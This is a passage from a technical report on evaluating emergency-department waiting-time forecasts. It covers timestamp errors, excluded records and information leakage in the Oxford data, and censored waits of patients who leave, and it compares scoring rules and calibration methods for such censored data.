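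The Oxford waits start at registration, so they include any wait for the nurse but not any time spent queuing at the reception desk. A hospital that advertises "time from arrival" needs to know how long patients can spend in that queue.

### Batches and edits

VA OIG's *VHA Needs More Reliable Data* (2021), an audit by the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, is the largest check of emergency department timestamps. It searched 4.6 million visits to 110 departments for suspicious patterns, without using observers, and found at least one in about 618,000 visits (14%).

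In roughly 449,000 of the visits, the system showed a doctor taking the patient before the nurse had done the triage. Some of these times were probably right. About 16% of these visits were in the two most urgent categories, whose patients may properly skip triage, and the hospital with the highest share of suspicious visits (58%) had no triage nurse during the two years studied.

Batches matter more for a waiting-time forecast. About 152,000 visits were part of a batch, in which a doctor took on three or more patients within one minute. The veterans' system records the wait as over when a doctor is first assigned, so if a doctor claims five patients at 20:00 and sees the last at 21:30, that patient's recorded wait is 90 minutes too short. A doctor in Baltimore who had claimed up to eight patients at once said he sometimes did so after talking to patients in the waiting room. In Palo Alto,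 doctors claimed patients early to share out the work.

The auditors also found about 14,700 edits at Baltimore that made stays look shorter, affecting 30% of visits there. The department's director made nearly all of them. About 7,100 changed the time by a multiple of 60 minutes, and about 3,700 brought a stay below the six-hour target. The auditors compared 30 of the edits with the patients' health records and found that the records did not support 22 of them.

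These edits changed the recorded time of departure, not the start of treatment, so they would have directly affected a forecast of the stay. The 3,700 edits alone could have raised the coverage of an interval ending at six hours by up to 7 percentage points. The edits are evidence about one director and don't show how staff usually respond to targets. At the other hospitals, the auditors saw no obvious intent to improve the figures.

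### What a ten-minute error does to the results

The quiet hours of the example department show how these errors affect an evaluation. Waits in those hours are exponential with a mean of 30 minutes. The forecast is exactly right, with an 80% interval from 3 to 69 minutes, and the only errors are in the records.

| Recorded waits | Below the interval | Inside | Above | CRPS (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
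| Accurate | 10% | 80% | 10% | 15.0 |
| 10 minutes too long | 0% | 86% | 14% | 16.5 |
| 10 minutes too short, negative waits kept | 36% | 57% | 7% | 16.5 |
| 10 minutes too short, negative waits set to zero | 36% | 57% | 7% | 15.0 |
| 10 minutes too short, negative waits deleted | 10% | 80% | 10% | 15.0 |

Late entry raises coverage to 86%, which might look like the result of a slightly cautious forecast. The PIT histogram shows the effect of late entry more clearly. No recorded wait can be shorter than ten minutes, so the histogram is empty below 0.28 and too high above it.

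If staff enter the start of treatment ten minutes early, 28% of patients have a negative recorded wait. Keeping those records makes a perfect forecast look very poor. Deleting them makes every result look perfect, although each remaining wait is still ten minutes too short. The deletion offsets the error exactly only because the waits are exponential, but this example is still a good reason not to treat a flat histogram as evidence that the records are accurate.

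Errors that vary from patient to patient usually spread out the recorded waits. They can produce the U-shaped histogram of an overconfident forecast, and they limit how good a score can get. Suppose a forecast gave every true wait exactly, and the records were wrong by eight minutes on average. Its CRPS would be eight minutes, because a point forecast's CRPS is its absolute error. A model could lower that score only by predicting the errors in the records.

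Timestamp errors distort short waits most, since ten minutes is a third of a 30-minute wait but a small part of a six-hour stay. Ward, Self and Froehle (2015), in *Effects of Common Data Errors in Electronic Health Records*, tested this by adding errors to the timestamps of 7,348 visits. In 2%, 4% or 7% of the data, they replaced some times with a wrong value, removed others, and added random or one-sided errors to the rest. Even the small error rates measurably changed the share of visits that seemed to meet the hospital's goals, and shorter intervals were more sensitive. One type of error partly offset another, so a total can look plausible even when its parts are wrong.

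Staff who enter times from memory may round them to the nearest five minutes. If the quiet-hour waits are rounded this way, an upper limit of 69 minutes covers 89.5% of them and a limit of 70 covers 91.1%. That difference comes entirely from the rounding, so it is no reason to prefer one forecast to another. Rounding also makes the PIT histogram uneven. The randomised PIT value described earlier corrects this if the random draw covers the whole five minutes instead of one, so that a recorded wait of 20 minutes gets a value between F(17.5) and F(22.5).

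A recorded wait of zero can mean that a doctor met the patient at the door or that the software copied one time into two fields. Only the real zeros belong in the evaluation, but both kinds look the same in a spreadsheet. At the hospital that Ward and colleagues observed, the software copied times for the first 12 days of the new system, so every admitted patient had identical times for arrival and for reaching a room.

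For eight days the same system recorded 23:59 as the exit time of every discharged patient. If it had also entered that default as the start of treatment, someone who registered at 10:00 would have had a recorded wait of 13 hours 59 minutes. Wrong dates are a worse problem. A patient who registers at 23:30 and starts treatment at 01:00 has waited 90 minutes, but if both times carry the first day's date, the calculated wait is minus 22½ hours. Most analysts would delete that record, although adding a day to the treatment time would correct it. Deleting such records would remove patients from around midnight, when the Oxford waits were among the longest.

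When a hospital has a four-hour target for length of stay, recorded stays may bunch just below 240 minutes because staff hurry or because someone edits the times. A good forecast should predict the effect of hurrying, which changes what patients experience, while edits change only the record. A chart of the recorded stays would show the bunching in either case, but a PIT histogram may not. A stay of 238 minutes can be long under one patient's forecast and short under another's, so the bunched stays may be spread across the histogram's bars. The target affects the wait for treatment only indirectly, if at all.

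### The records that Oxford left out

Arora and colleagues started with 454,983 records and kept 352,178. They discarded those with missing fields, negative waits, waits of 14 hours or more, or ages of 110 or more. They chose strict rules to avoid guessing missing values, which is reasonable for building a model. But the rules removed 22.6% of the records, and they don't report how many were removed for each reason.

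A live system can't discard these patients. Someone whose sex is missing from the record still wants a forecast, and nobody knows at registration which waits will turn out negative. Suppose 90% intervals cover 90% of the patients who remain, and the test year lost the same share of records as the other years. Coverage for all patients could be from 70%, if the intervals missed every discarded wait, to 92%, if they covered every one. Neither extreme is likely, but the published results don't support a narrower range.

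The direction of the bias depends on when records go missing. Arora and colleagues note that incomplete entries are more likely when staff are busy, which suggests that busy periods lost more records. If the example department lost 10% of its quiet-hour records and 35% of its busy-hour ones, those losses alone would lower the correct forecast's average CRPS from 37.5 minutes to 33.9. The coverage of the pooled 80% interval would rise only to 81%. As with most of the Oxford results, comparisons between methods on the same patients are safer than the scores themselves.

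The 14-hour limit removes longer waits from the data, so they can't count as misses. The forest also gives them no probability, because the same limit applied to its training data. In Oxford between 2014 and 2018, most such records were probably mistakes. But if one patient in 1,000 really did wait 15 hours, including those patients would raise every method's average CRPS by about three quarters of a minute. The ranking might not change, but coverage of the longest waits would look worse. A hospital where long waits are now common should check these waits against a second record before deleting them.

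People who left before treatment have no treatment time, so the rule on missing fields probably removed them too. *Characterization of emergency department abandonment using a real-time location system* reports that their recorded departure times tend to be later than the actual ones, because nobody notes that they have left until a nurse looks for them.

It is also unclear whether the researchers included the discarded patients when they counted the queue. Patients with incomplete records were waiting too, so if the researchers removed them before counting, the queue lengths in the data were shorter than the real ones. A model in live use would then receive larger queue lengths than those it was fitted to.

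### Two forecasts, two sets of patients

The second Oxford forecast doesn't cover the 52,725 patients who started treatment without an assessment, so part of the fall in CRPS from 24.7 to 22.4 minutes may come from leaving those patients out.

That change could make the published improvement of 9% too high or too low. Suppose the test year had the same share of unassessed patients, about 16%. If doctors saw them quickly and the registration forecast's average CRPS for them was 15 minutes, its average for everyone else must have been 26.5 minutes, and the second forecast improved on that by 15%. If those patients were hard to predict and the average CRPS for them was 35 minutes, the improvement for everyone else was under 2%.

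The remedy is to score both forecasts on only the patients who had an assessment. Both predict the time at which treatment starts, and the CRPS is the same whatever starting point that time is measured from, so the difference in scores would then measure how much the forecast improved between registration and assessment. The unassessed patients should have a separate line in the table. A missing assessment can also be a recording error. *The Effects of Displaying the Time Targets of the Manchester Triage System* treats a missing triage time as a sign that the patient went straight to a doctor, which is plausible but would also count any patient whose nurse forgot to enter the time.

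### Information from after the forecast

Several of the Oxford inputs may include information that nobody had when the forecast was due, and the article doesn't settle all of these cases.

The nurse assigns the urgency category at the initial assessment, after registration, yet the researchers used it to decide which patients to include in the test of the registration forecast. A live system would have to issue forecasts at registration for urgent patients too, or recognise them some other way. The effect is probably small, because about 95% of the patients in the cleaned data were in the two less urgent categories. But the 52,725 patients without an assessment also have a category, so staff must have entered some categories at another time, possibly after treatment began.

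The resource code is a bigger concern. John's was VB04Z, one of 12 codes that, according to Arora and colleagues, reflect the level of resources a patient needs and are assigned at the initial assessment. A nurse could choose the code then, based on what the patient will probably need. But a clerk could also work it out later from the tests and treatment the patient received, and a forecast made at assessment would then rely on events that hadn't happened yet. It is unclear whether the Oxford codes depended on later treatment. The hospital could find out by checking when staff first entered the code, or by refitting the model without it and seeing how much worse the score gets.

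For data protection reasons, the hospital didn't release its staff schedules, so the researchers estimated staffing by counting the different staff codes on each hour's discharges. If John's forecast at 19:39 used the count for 19:00 to 20:00, it included discharges from the following 21 minutes, which are informative because they free doctors for the next patients. Using the previous hour's count would avoid this problem, but the article doesn't specify the hour. The staff count had little importance by itself, but ratios of the queue to the staff count were among the most important inputs.

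The article lists the time "from registration to the start-of-treatment" among the inputs to the second forecast, which is almost certainly a slip for the time from registration to *assessment*. John's total wait from registration to treatment was 104 minutes, and subtracting the 18 minutes before his assessment gives exactly the wait being forecast. A model given the total wait would have had a far smaller average error than the 31.5 minutes that Arora and colleagues report.

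The benchmark may instead have had an unfair advantage. The article doesn't specify whether the p-hour average sorts earlier patients by their hour of arrival or by the hour their treatment started. If it used arrival, the average included people who were still waiting when the forecast was due, which would make the forest's measured skill too low.

Late entry causes a similar problem even when the entered time is correct. Suppose a doctor starts treating a patient at 19:45 but doesn't enter that time until 20:10. At 20:00 the live system still counts the patient as waiting, but the finished record shows that they had already left the queue. A test on finished records therefore uses a more accurate queue than the forecaster will have in practice. The South African tracking system described in *Active patient queue dynamics in a district hospital emergency centre* also lets staff change timestamps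 afterwards, so the database may no longer hold the value that was on the screen.

### Checks to run before scoring

Vanbrabant, Martin and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of input data in emergency department simulations*, sort the faults in emergency records into missing data, wrong data, and correct data that needs work before use. They also provide free software that automates many of the tests for these faults, and they tried it on records from a Belgian university hospital. Automated tests are useful, but they find only the faults their designers anticipated. The veterans' health service ran four automated tests every quarter, and over two years the tests flagged none of the ten hospitals with the highest shares of suspicious visits.

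A hospital can do most of the following in a few weeks:

1. Ask staff which action creates each timestamp, and list the dates on which the software or the definitions changed. Don't fit a model on one side of such a date and test it on the other without checking the effect.
2. Send someone with a watch to follow about 120 patients, at busy and quiet times, starting from the door. If a quarter of the treatment times are wrong by more than ten minutes, a sample of that size will measure the share to within about 8 percentage points.
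3. Count how many times end in 0 or 5. With no rounding it should be about 20%. Count the entries at 00:00 and 23:59 and the waits of exactly zero as well, week by week, because a software fault may last only a few days.
4. List the visits with events out of order and the doctors who started three or more patients in one minute. Repair dates and times from a second record where possible, and delete only what remains.
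5. Plot waits and stays minute by minute around any target. If they bunch, compare the original entries with the edited ones.
6. Publish the number of records removed for each reason, by hour of arrival. Then calculate coverage twice, counting all the removed patients as misses and then as hits.
7. For every input, find the time at which staff *entered* it, and rebuild the forecast using only entries made before the forecast was due. If the system doesn't keep entry times, run the forecast live for a month, save each one as it is issued, and compare its scores with those from the finished records.
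8. Fix one list of patients for all the forecasts under comparison before looking at any scores.

The watch and the live month take the most work, but they are the only checks here that can find errors that look plausible in the database. If there is time for only one, the watch should come first, because a steady error in the recorded waits can stay hidden for as long as the hospital relies on its own records. An error in the inputs makes a forecast worse in use than it was in testing, and later coverage figures will usually show that.

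## How to count patients who leave or are still waiting

Even accurate timestamps can't show how long a patient who left without being seen would have waited. If someone registers at 20:00 and leaves at 21:30, the hospital knows only that the wait would have been longer than 90 minutes. Statisticians call this a *censored* wait. Patients who are still waiting when the analyst collects the data also have censored waits. Dropping both groups from an evaluation removes long waits more often than short ones.

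### How many leave, and when

In *Waiting Patiently*, Batt and Terwiesch (2013) studied walk-in patients at a large American teaching hospital from 2009 to 2011. Nobody in level 1, the most urgent of the hospital's five triage levels, left before treatment. In levels 2 to 5, the shares who left were 1.7%, 9.5%, 4.7% and 7.4%, or about 6.5% across the four levels. Level 3 had both the highest share and the longest average wait, 1.9 hours. These figures are old, so a hospital should count its own patients who leave, preferably by hour and triage level.

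The hospital posted no waiting times and didn't usually tell patients their triage level, so patients had to judge from what they saw. For a level 3 patient facing a wait of about 77 minutes, the predicted chance of leaving was 2% if the waiting room was nearly empty on arrival and 19% if it was crowded. In the final version of *Waiting Patiently*, published in 2015, one more person in the queue raised the chance of leaving as much as waiting another 25 minutes did, and one more arrival raised it as much as waiting another 5 minutes did. The draft's estimates were 15 and 9 minutes, so the direction of these effects is more certain than their size.

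Patients also seemed to work out who would be seen before them. In the draft, the arrival of a sicker patient raised the chance of leaving by about one percentage point, while the arrival of a less sick one had no discernible effect. People therefore leave partly because they expect a long wait, which makes it hard to estimate how long they would have waited had they stayed.

### The treated wait and the full wait

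A forecast can predict the *treated wait*, which is the wait of patients who stay until treatment. It can instead predict the *full wait*, which is how long a patient would have to wait for treatment, whether or not they stay. Someone deciding whether to stay needs the full wait, while a manager predicting next month's official average may need only the treated wait.

Suppose full waits are exponential with a mean of 120 minutes. Each patient's patience is also exponential, with a mean of 360 minutes, and is independent of the wait. Patients leave if their patience runs out before they are treated. Treatment then ends waits at a rate of 1/120 per minute and departure at a rate of 1/360, for a combined rate of 1/90. A quarter of patients leave, and those who are treated wait 90 minutes on average.

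A correct forecast of the full wait has a 90% upper limit of 276 minutes. Only 4.6% of treated patients exceed it, instead of the expected 10%, so a test on treated patients would suggest that the forecast is too cautious. A forecast built on treated patients has a limit of 207 minutes, which exactly 10% of them exceed. It would pass the same test, but a patient determined to stay has a 17.8% chance of waiting more than 207 minutes.

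The gap is smaller when fewer people leave. With the same kind of distributions, the 17.8% falls to 15.5% if 19% of patients leave, and to 12.4% if 9.5% do. Patients who arrive at a crowded waiting room would therefore get the least reliable limit.

The Oxford forecasts predict the treated wait, because Arora and colleagues measured both of their waits to the start of treatment and discarded incomplete records. This is a reasonable target for comparing methods on past data. It is a problem for a public display, because the display can change who leaves and therefore which waits count as treated. The American College of Emergency Physicians has warned that queue information could lead people who need care to go home, as Batt and Terwiesch note.

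### Survival curves

The standard way to estimate the full wait is a *Kaplan–Meier curve*, which counts censored patients as waiting until they leave or observation ends. Suppose five patients register. One starts treatment after 30 minutes, one leaves after 50, two start treatment after 70 and 110, and one leaves after 130. At 30 minutes, one of the five waiting patients starts treatment, so the estimated chance of a longer wait is 4/5. At 70 minutes, one of the three still waiting starts treatment, and the estimated chance of waiting longer than that falls to 4/5 × 2/3 = 53%. Using only the treated patients would give 1/3, or 33%.

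The curve assumes that patients who leave at a given moment would have faced the same remaining waits as those who stay. This is more plausible within a group, such as patients with the same triage level and a similar queue ahead of them, than across all patients.

Estimating the full wait also requires the times at which people left. At the hospital that Batt and Terwiesch studied, staff called an absent patient up to three times before closing the record. The time until closing averaged more than four hours, about triple the mean wait of those who stayed, so using it as the departure time would seriously inflate the estimate. If waits are exponential, the estimated mean full wait is the total time spent waiting divided by the number of treatments. The 100 patients in the example waited 9,000 minutes in total and 75 were treated, which gives 9,000 ÷ 75 = 120 minutes. Counting the 25 who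 left as waiting 270 minutes each raises the estimate to 180 minutes.

Yefenof, Goldberg and colleagues (2018), in *Self-reporting and screening*, separate patients who announce that they are leaving from those who leave without telling anyone. An announced departure gives only a minimum for the full wait, which is the time until staff would have called the patient for treatment. A silent departure can be more informative, because staff discover it when they make that call, so the full wait is known. The team used 2008 data from an American emergency department, with 43,600 patients in the "urgent" group alone, and assumed that patience and full wait are unrelated within each level of urgency.

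Batt and Terwiesch, who had no departure times, estimated how long each patient who left would have waited by averaging the waits of the nearest patients before and after who stayed. When they tried this on patients whose waits they knew, half of the estimates were within 18 minutes of the actual wait and the average error was zero. But the errors had a standard deviation of 1.1 hours, and they couldn't check the estimates for patients who left. Averaging two waits also removes some of the spread that a probabilistic forecast has to predict, so the method is better suited to studying why people leave than to testing coverage.

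### Weighting the patients who remain

Another remedy gives more weight to patients who waited longer than many others would have. In the example, the chance that a patient is willing to wait 276 minutes is e^(−276/360), or 46%. At that point, 4.6% of all patients are still waiting. Dividing by 0.46 gives 10%, the correct share of full waits over 276 minutes.

The same weights can correct the Brier score at a threshold t. A patient treated by t gets a weight of 1 divided by the chance of having stayed until treatment, and one still waiting at t gets 1 divided by the chance of having stayed until t. Patients who left before t get zero weight because we can't know whether they would have been treated by t. Adding up the weighted penalties over all thresholds gives a censored version of the CRPS. The sum has to stop while a fair number of patients are still waiting, because beyond that point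 a few patients with very large weights would dominate the result.

*Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (Rindt, Hu and colleagues, 2021) shows that the weighted Brier score is proper if the chance of staying is known and is the same for patients with different characteristics. If that chance varies and the evaluator uses one overall curve for it, a wrong forecast can score better than the true distribution. In the paper's counterexample, the true distribution scored 0.220 and a false one scored 0.204 (lower is better).

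Emergency departments are likely to have this problem, because crowding affects both how long patients wait and whether they leave. The evaluator can make separate estimates of the chance of staying for different queue lengths and triage levels. But evaluating a model of waits then requires a second model of how long patients are willing to wait, and Rindt and colleagues point out that this second model must also be evaluated.

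### Scores that use leavers directly

The *censored logarithmic score* needs no weights. It is the ordinary logarithmic score for a treated patient and −log(1 − F(y)) for a patient who left after y minutes, where 1 − F(y) is the forecast chance of a wait longer than y minutes. A forecast that gave a high chance of treatment within an hour therefore scores badly for a patient who left untreated after three hours. Rindt and colleagues prove that this score is proper if wait and patience are independent among patients with the same recorded characteristics.

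Avati, Duan and colleagues (2018), in *Countdown Regression*, proposed a censored CRPS instead, because the logarithmic score punishes surprises so heavily that models trained on it can become too vague. Their *survival-CRPS* is

∫₀^y F(x)² dx + d × ∫_y^∞ (1 − F(x))² dx

where d is 1 for a treated patient and 0 for a censored one. A leaver adds a penalty for any probability of treatment before the departure, and nothing for later thresholds. The paper calls the score proper, but Rindt and colleagues show that it isn't.

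The score goes wrong at thresholds after a patient leaves. At 200 minutes, a patient treated at 50 minutes still counts as "treated by now", but one who left at 50 minutes is no longer included in the sum. Treated patients are therefore over-represented, and the score favours forecasts that are too short. In the extreme case where every wait is censored at the same time c, the best-scoring forecast is that treatment is certain by c.

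For the running example, the table compares a correct forecast of the full wait (mean 120 minutes), a forecast of the treated wait (mean 90 minutes) and an exponential forecast (mean 105 minutes).

| Measure | Mean 120 | Mean 105 | Mean 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated patients above the 90% limit | 4.6% | 6.8% | 10.0% |
| Patients above it if everyone stayed | 10.0% | 13.3% | 17.8% |
| CRPS, treated patients only (minutes) | 47.1 | 45.6 | 45.0 |
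| CRPS if everyone stayed (minutes) | 60.0 | 60.5 | 62.1 |
| Censored logarithmic score | 4.341 | 4.348 | 4.375 |
| Survival-CRPS (minutes) | 41.1 | 40.7 | 41.3 |

Testing the three forecasts only on treated patients ranks them in exactly the wrong order for the full wait, while the censored logarithmic score ranks them correctly. The survival-CRPS gives the best score to the forecast that is 15 minutes too short on average.

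A hospital should therefore use the censored logarithmic score, with the probability of each recorded minute in place of the density. If its forecasts consist of a few past waits, it should use the weighted CRPS instead. The survival-CRPS is simple, and its bias is small if only 1% or 2% of patients leave, but it is hard to recommend when a quarter of them do.

### Calibration tests with leavers

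A patient who leaves before treatment has no exact PIT value, because the full wait is unknown. If the forecast gave a 57% chance of treatment by the time the patient left, the PIT value must lie between 0.57 and 1. Haider, Hoehn and colleagues (2018) introduced *D-calibration* in *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions*. This method spreads the patient's count evenly over the possible range. The evaluator then checks whether the histogram is flat, by eye or with the chi-squared test that *Conformalized Survival Distributions* (2024) describes.

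The method fills in the missing waits from the forecast being tested, so the even spread is correct if that forecast is correct but can be wrong otherwise. Avati and colleagues warn that this can make calibration look too good when most cases are censored. In the example, D-calibration would put 15.8% of patients above the 207-minute limit, fairly close to the true 17.8%. But if 75% of patients left, it would put 27% above the limit of a forecast built on treated patients, when the correct figure was 56%. The warning matters more for the mortality records Avati and colleagues used, in which only 2.6% of patients had a recorded death, than for most waiting rooms.

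The paper's own alternative has the same fault as the survival-CRPS. When it checks a quantile, it leaves out censored patients who departed before that time. It would find only 6.1% of patients above the correct limit of 276 minutes.

A Kaplan–Meier curve of the PIT values avoids both problems. It treats leavers as censored at the PIT value they had reached, and shows the share of PIT values above 0.9. In the example, it gives the correct 10% for the full-wait forecast and 17.8% for the other. But few patients remain near the top of the scale, so a hospital with many leavers needs a large sample. Another check, *Kaplan–Meier calibration*, compares the average forecast curve with the Kaplan–Meier curve of the waits. Like marginal calibration, it can miss errors that cancel between patients.

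### Why conformal methods give lower limits

*Conformalized Survival Analysis*, by Candès, Lei and Ren, adapts conformal prediction to censored data. It produces lower limits, such as "a 90% chance of waiting at least 12 minutes", partly because the time a patient spends in the waiting room before leaving is never longer than the full wait would have been. Any valid lower limit for the recorded times is therefore also valid for the full waits. In the example, the limit based on recorded times would be 9.5 minutes, and the best possible limit is 12.6 minutes.

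To get closer to the best limit, the method keeps only cases with a late censoring time and reweights them to resemble everybody. It assumes that wait and censoring time are unrelated among patients with the same recorded characteristics. Coverage is approximately right if *either* the model of censoring or the model of waits is accurate, which is an advantage over simple weighting. Gui, Hore and colleagues (2022) developed a version with less cautious limits in *Conformalized survival analysis with adaptive cutoffs*.

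The basic method also needs a censoring time for every case, including the completed ones. These times are known if cases are censored only because the data end on a certain date, but not if patients can leave, because nobody knows how much longer a treated patient would have stayed. *Conformalized Survival Analysis* extends the lower limits to other kinds of censoring, but patients mostly want an upper limit. No method can guarantee a useful upper limit without assumptions about how long leavers would have waited if they had stayed.

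### When patients know more than the record

All these remedies assume that the record includes whatever links leaving to the wait. Suppose instead that, within one triage level, a nurse tells half of the patients that they will be seen fairly soon and warns the other half of a long wait, but nobody records what the nurse said. In the first group, full waits average 60 minutes and nobody leaves. In the second group, full waits and patience both average 180 minutes, and half of the patients leave.

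As before, the average full wait is 120 minutes and a quarter of all patients leave. The results for the 90% upper limit are worse:

| Method | 90% upper limit | Chance of exceeding it by staying |
|---|---|---|
| Treated patients only | 162 minutes | 23.7% |
| Kaplan–Meier curve | 246 minutes | 13.5% |
| True full waits | 296 minutes | 10.0% |

The survival curve removes much but not all of the error, because the patients who leave would have waited longer than those who remain. Weighting by one overall chance of staying converges to the same wrong value.

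No test on these records can detect the error, because a department whose waits followed the Kaplan–Meier curve, and whose patients left regardless of how much longer they would have waited, could produce exactly the same data. Used as a single forecast for everyone, the curve would even get a better censored logarithmic score than the true distribution. If the patients who left were mainly those whom staff would have seen quickly, the curve would overstate waits instead of understating them.

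A forecaster can reduce the problem by recording more of what patients see. Batt and Terwiesch used ordinary timestamps to reconstruct the number of people waiting, recent arrivals and recent departures, and a model of the full wait can include these. Bolandifar, DeHoratius and Olsen (2023) likewise study waiting time, queue length and service rate as causes of leaving in *Modeling abandonment behavior among patients*, whereas many earlier models drew patience from a fixed distribution. If adding these inputs hardly changes the forecasts, that is reassuring, but the comparison can't show the effect of things that weren't recorded, such as a conversation with the nurse.

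### Waits that are not over yet

In live use, even some patients who will stay until they are seen are still waiting when the forecast is made. A rolling average of completed waits leaves these patients out, so it underestimates waiting times just as a queue builds up.

Suppose that from 18:00 a patient arrives every six minutes and staff start a treatment every ten minutes, in order of arrival. The first patient waits zero minutes, the next four, the next eight and so on. By 20:00 staff have started 13 treatments, after an average wait of 24 minutes, but a patient who arrives at 20:00 will wait 80. If arrivals then stop, the average eventually becomes too high. A patient who arrives at 21:30 can start treatment at once, although those who started in the previous two hours waited 58 minutes on average.

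Adding the seven people in the waiting room as censored waits helps surprisingly little. The median wait is 24 minutes among treated patients and only 32 on a Kaplan–Meier curve that includes everyone. The latest arrivals have waited the least so far and have the longest waits still ahead, so censoring is again linked to the wait. The queue-length rule does much better here, because eight more treatments have to start, ten minutes apart, which gives exactly 80 minutes.

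A historical test can hide this weakness. Patients who *arrived* between 19:00 and 20:00 waited 58 minutes on average, but most of them were still waiting at 20:00, so a live display could not have calculated that figure. It could have used only the average for patients whose treatment *started* in that hour, which was 36 minutes. Using the 58-minute average in the test cuts the benchmark's error for the next patient from 44 minutes to 22, which makes a new model look less skilful than it is. The Oxford p-hour average may have had this unfair advantage.

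When a hospital refits its model, it should leave out the newest arrivals as a group until nearly all of their waits are complete. Short waits finish first, so including only the completed ones would make waits look shorter than they are.

### Records that would settle the question

Ordinary records are often not enough to tell which target a forecast meets. In the first example, 4.6% of patients certainly had a full wait of more than 276 minutes, because they were still there at that point. Another 23.8% had left earlier, so the true share could be between 4.6% and 28.5%. For the 207-minute limit, the range is 10% to 32.5%. Without an assumption about how long the patients who left would have waited, either limit could be correct, but the 207-minute limit is correct only if none of those who left before 207 minutes would have waited longer than that.

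The most useful extra record is the time when staff first call a patient who turns out to have left. Many departments already make these calls and could save the time of the first one separately from the time when they close the file. When a patient says they are leaving, staff can keep the name in the queue and record when its turn comes. Either time gives the full wait directly, as long as staff would have called the patient at the same time had the patient stayed.

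Knowing how long leavers would have waited makes the two forecasts easy to tell apart. In the example, 26% of leavers would have waited longer than 276 minutes and 41% longer than 207 minutes. Among all patients, including those treated, the shares are 10% and 17.8%. Following up a random sample of leavers is enough for a first answer. If a quarter of patients leave, a sample of 200 leavers spread over many days would add a margin of error of only about 1.5 percentage points to the overall share.

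The next best option is to record when patients leave, using badges, a sign-out desk or text messages to check whether they are still there. Departure times would let the hospital use survival curves and the censored logarithmic score, with the assumptions those require. Until it has one of these records, a hospital with the 207-minute limit should word it as a statement about the past, saying that nine in ten patients *who stayed for treatment* started it within 207 minutes.
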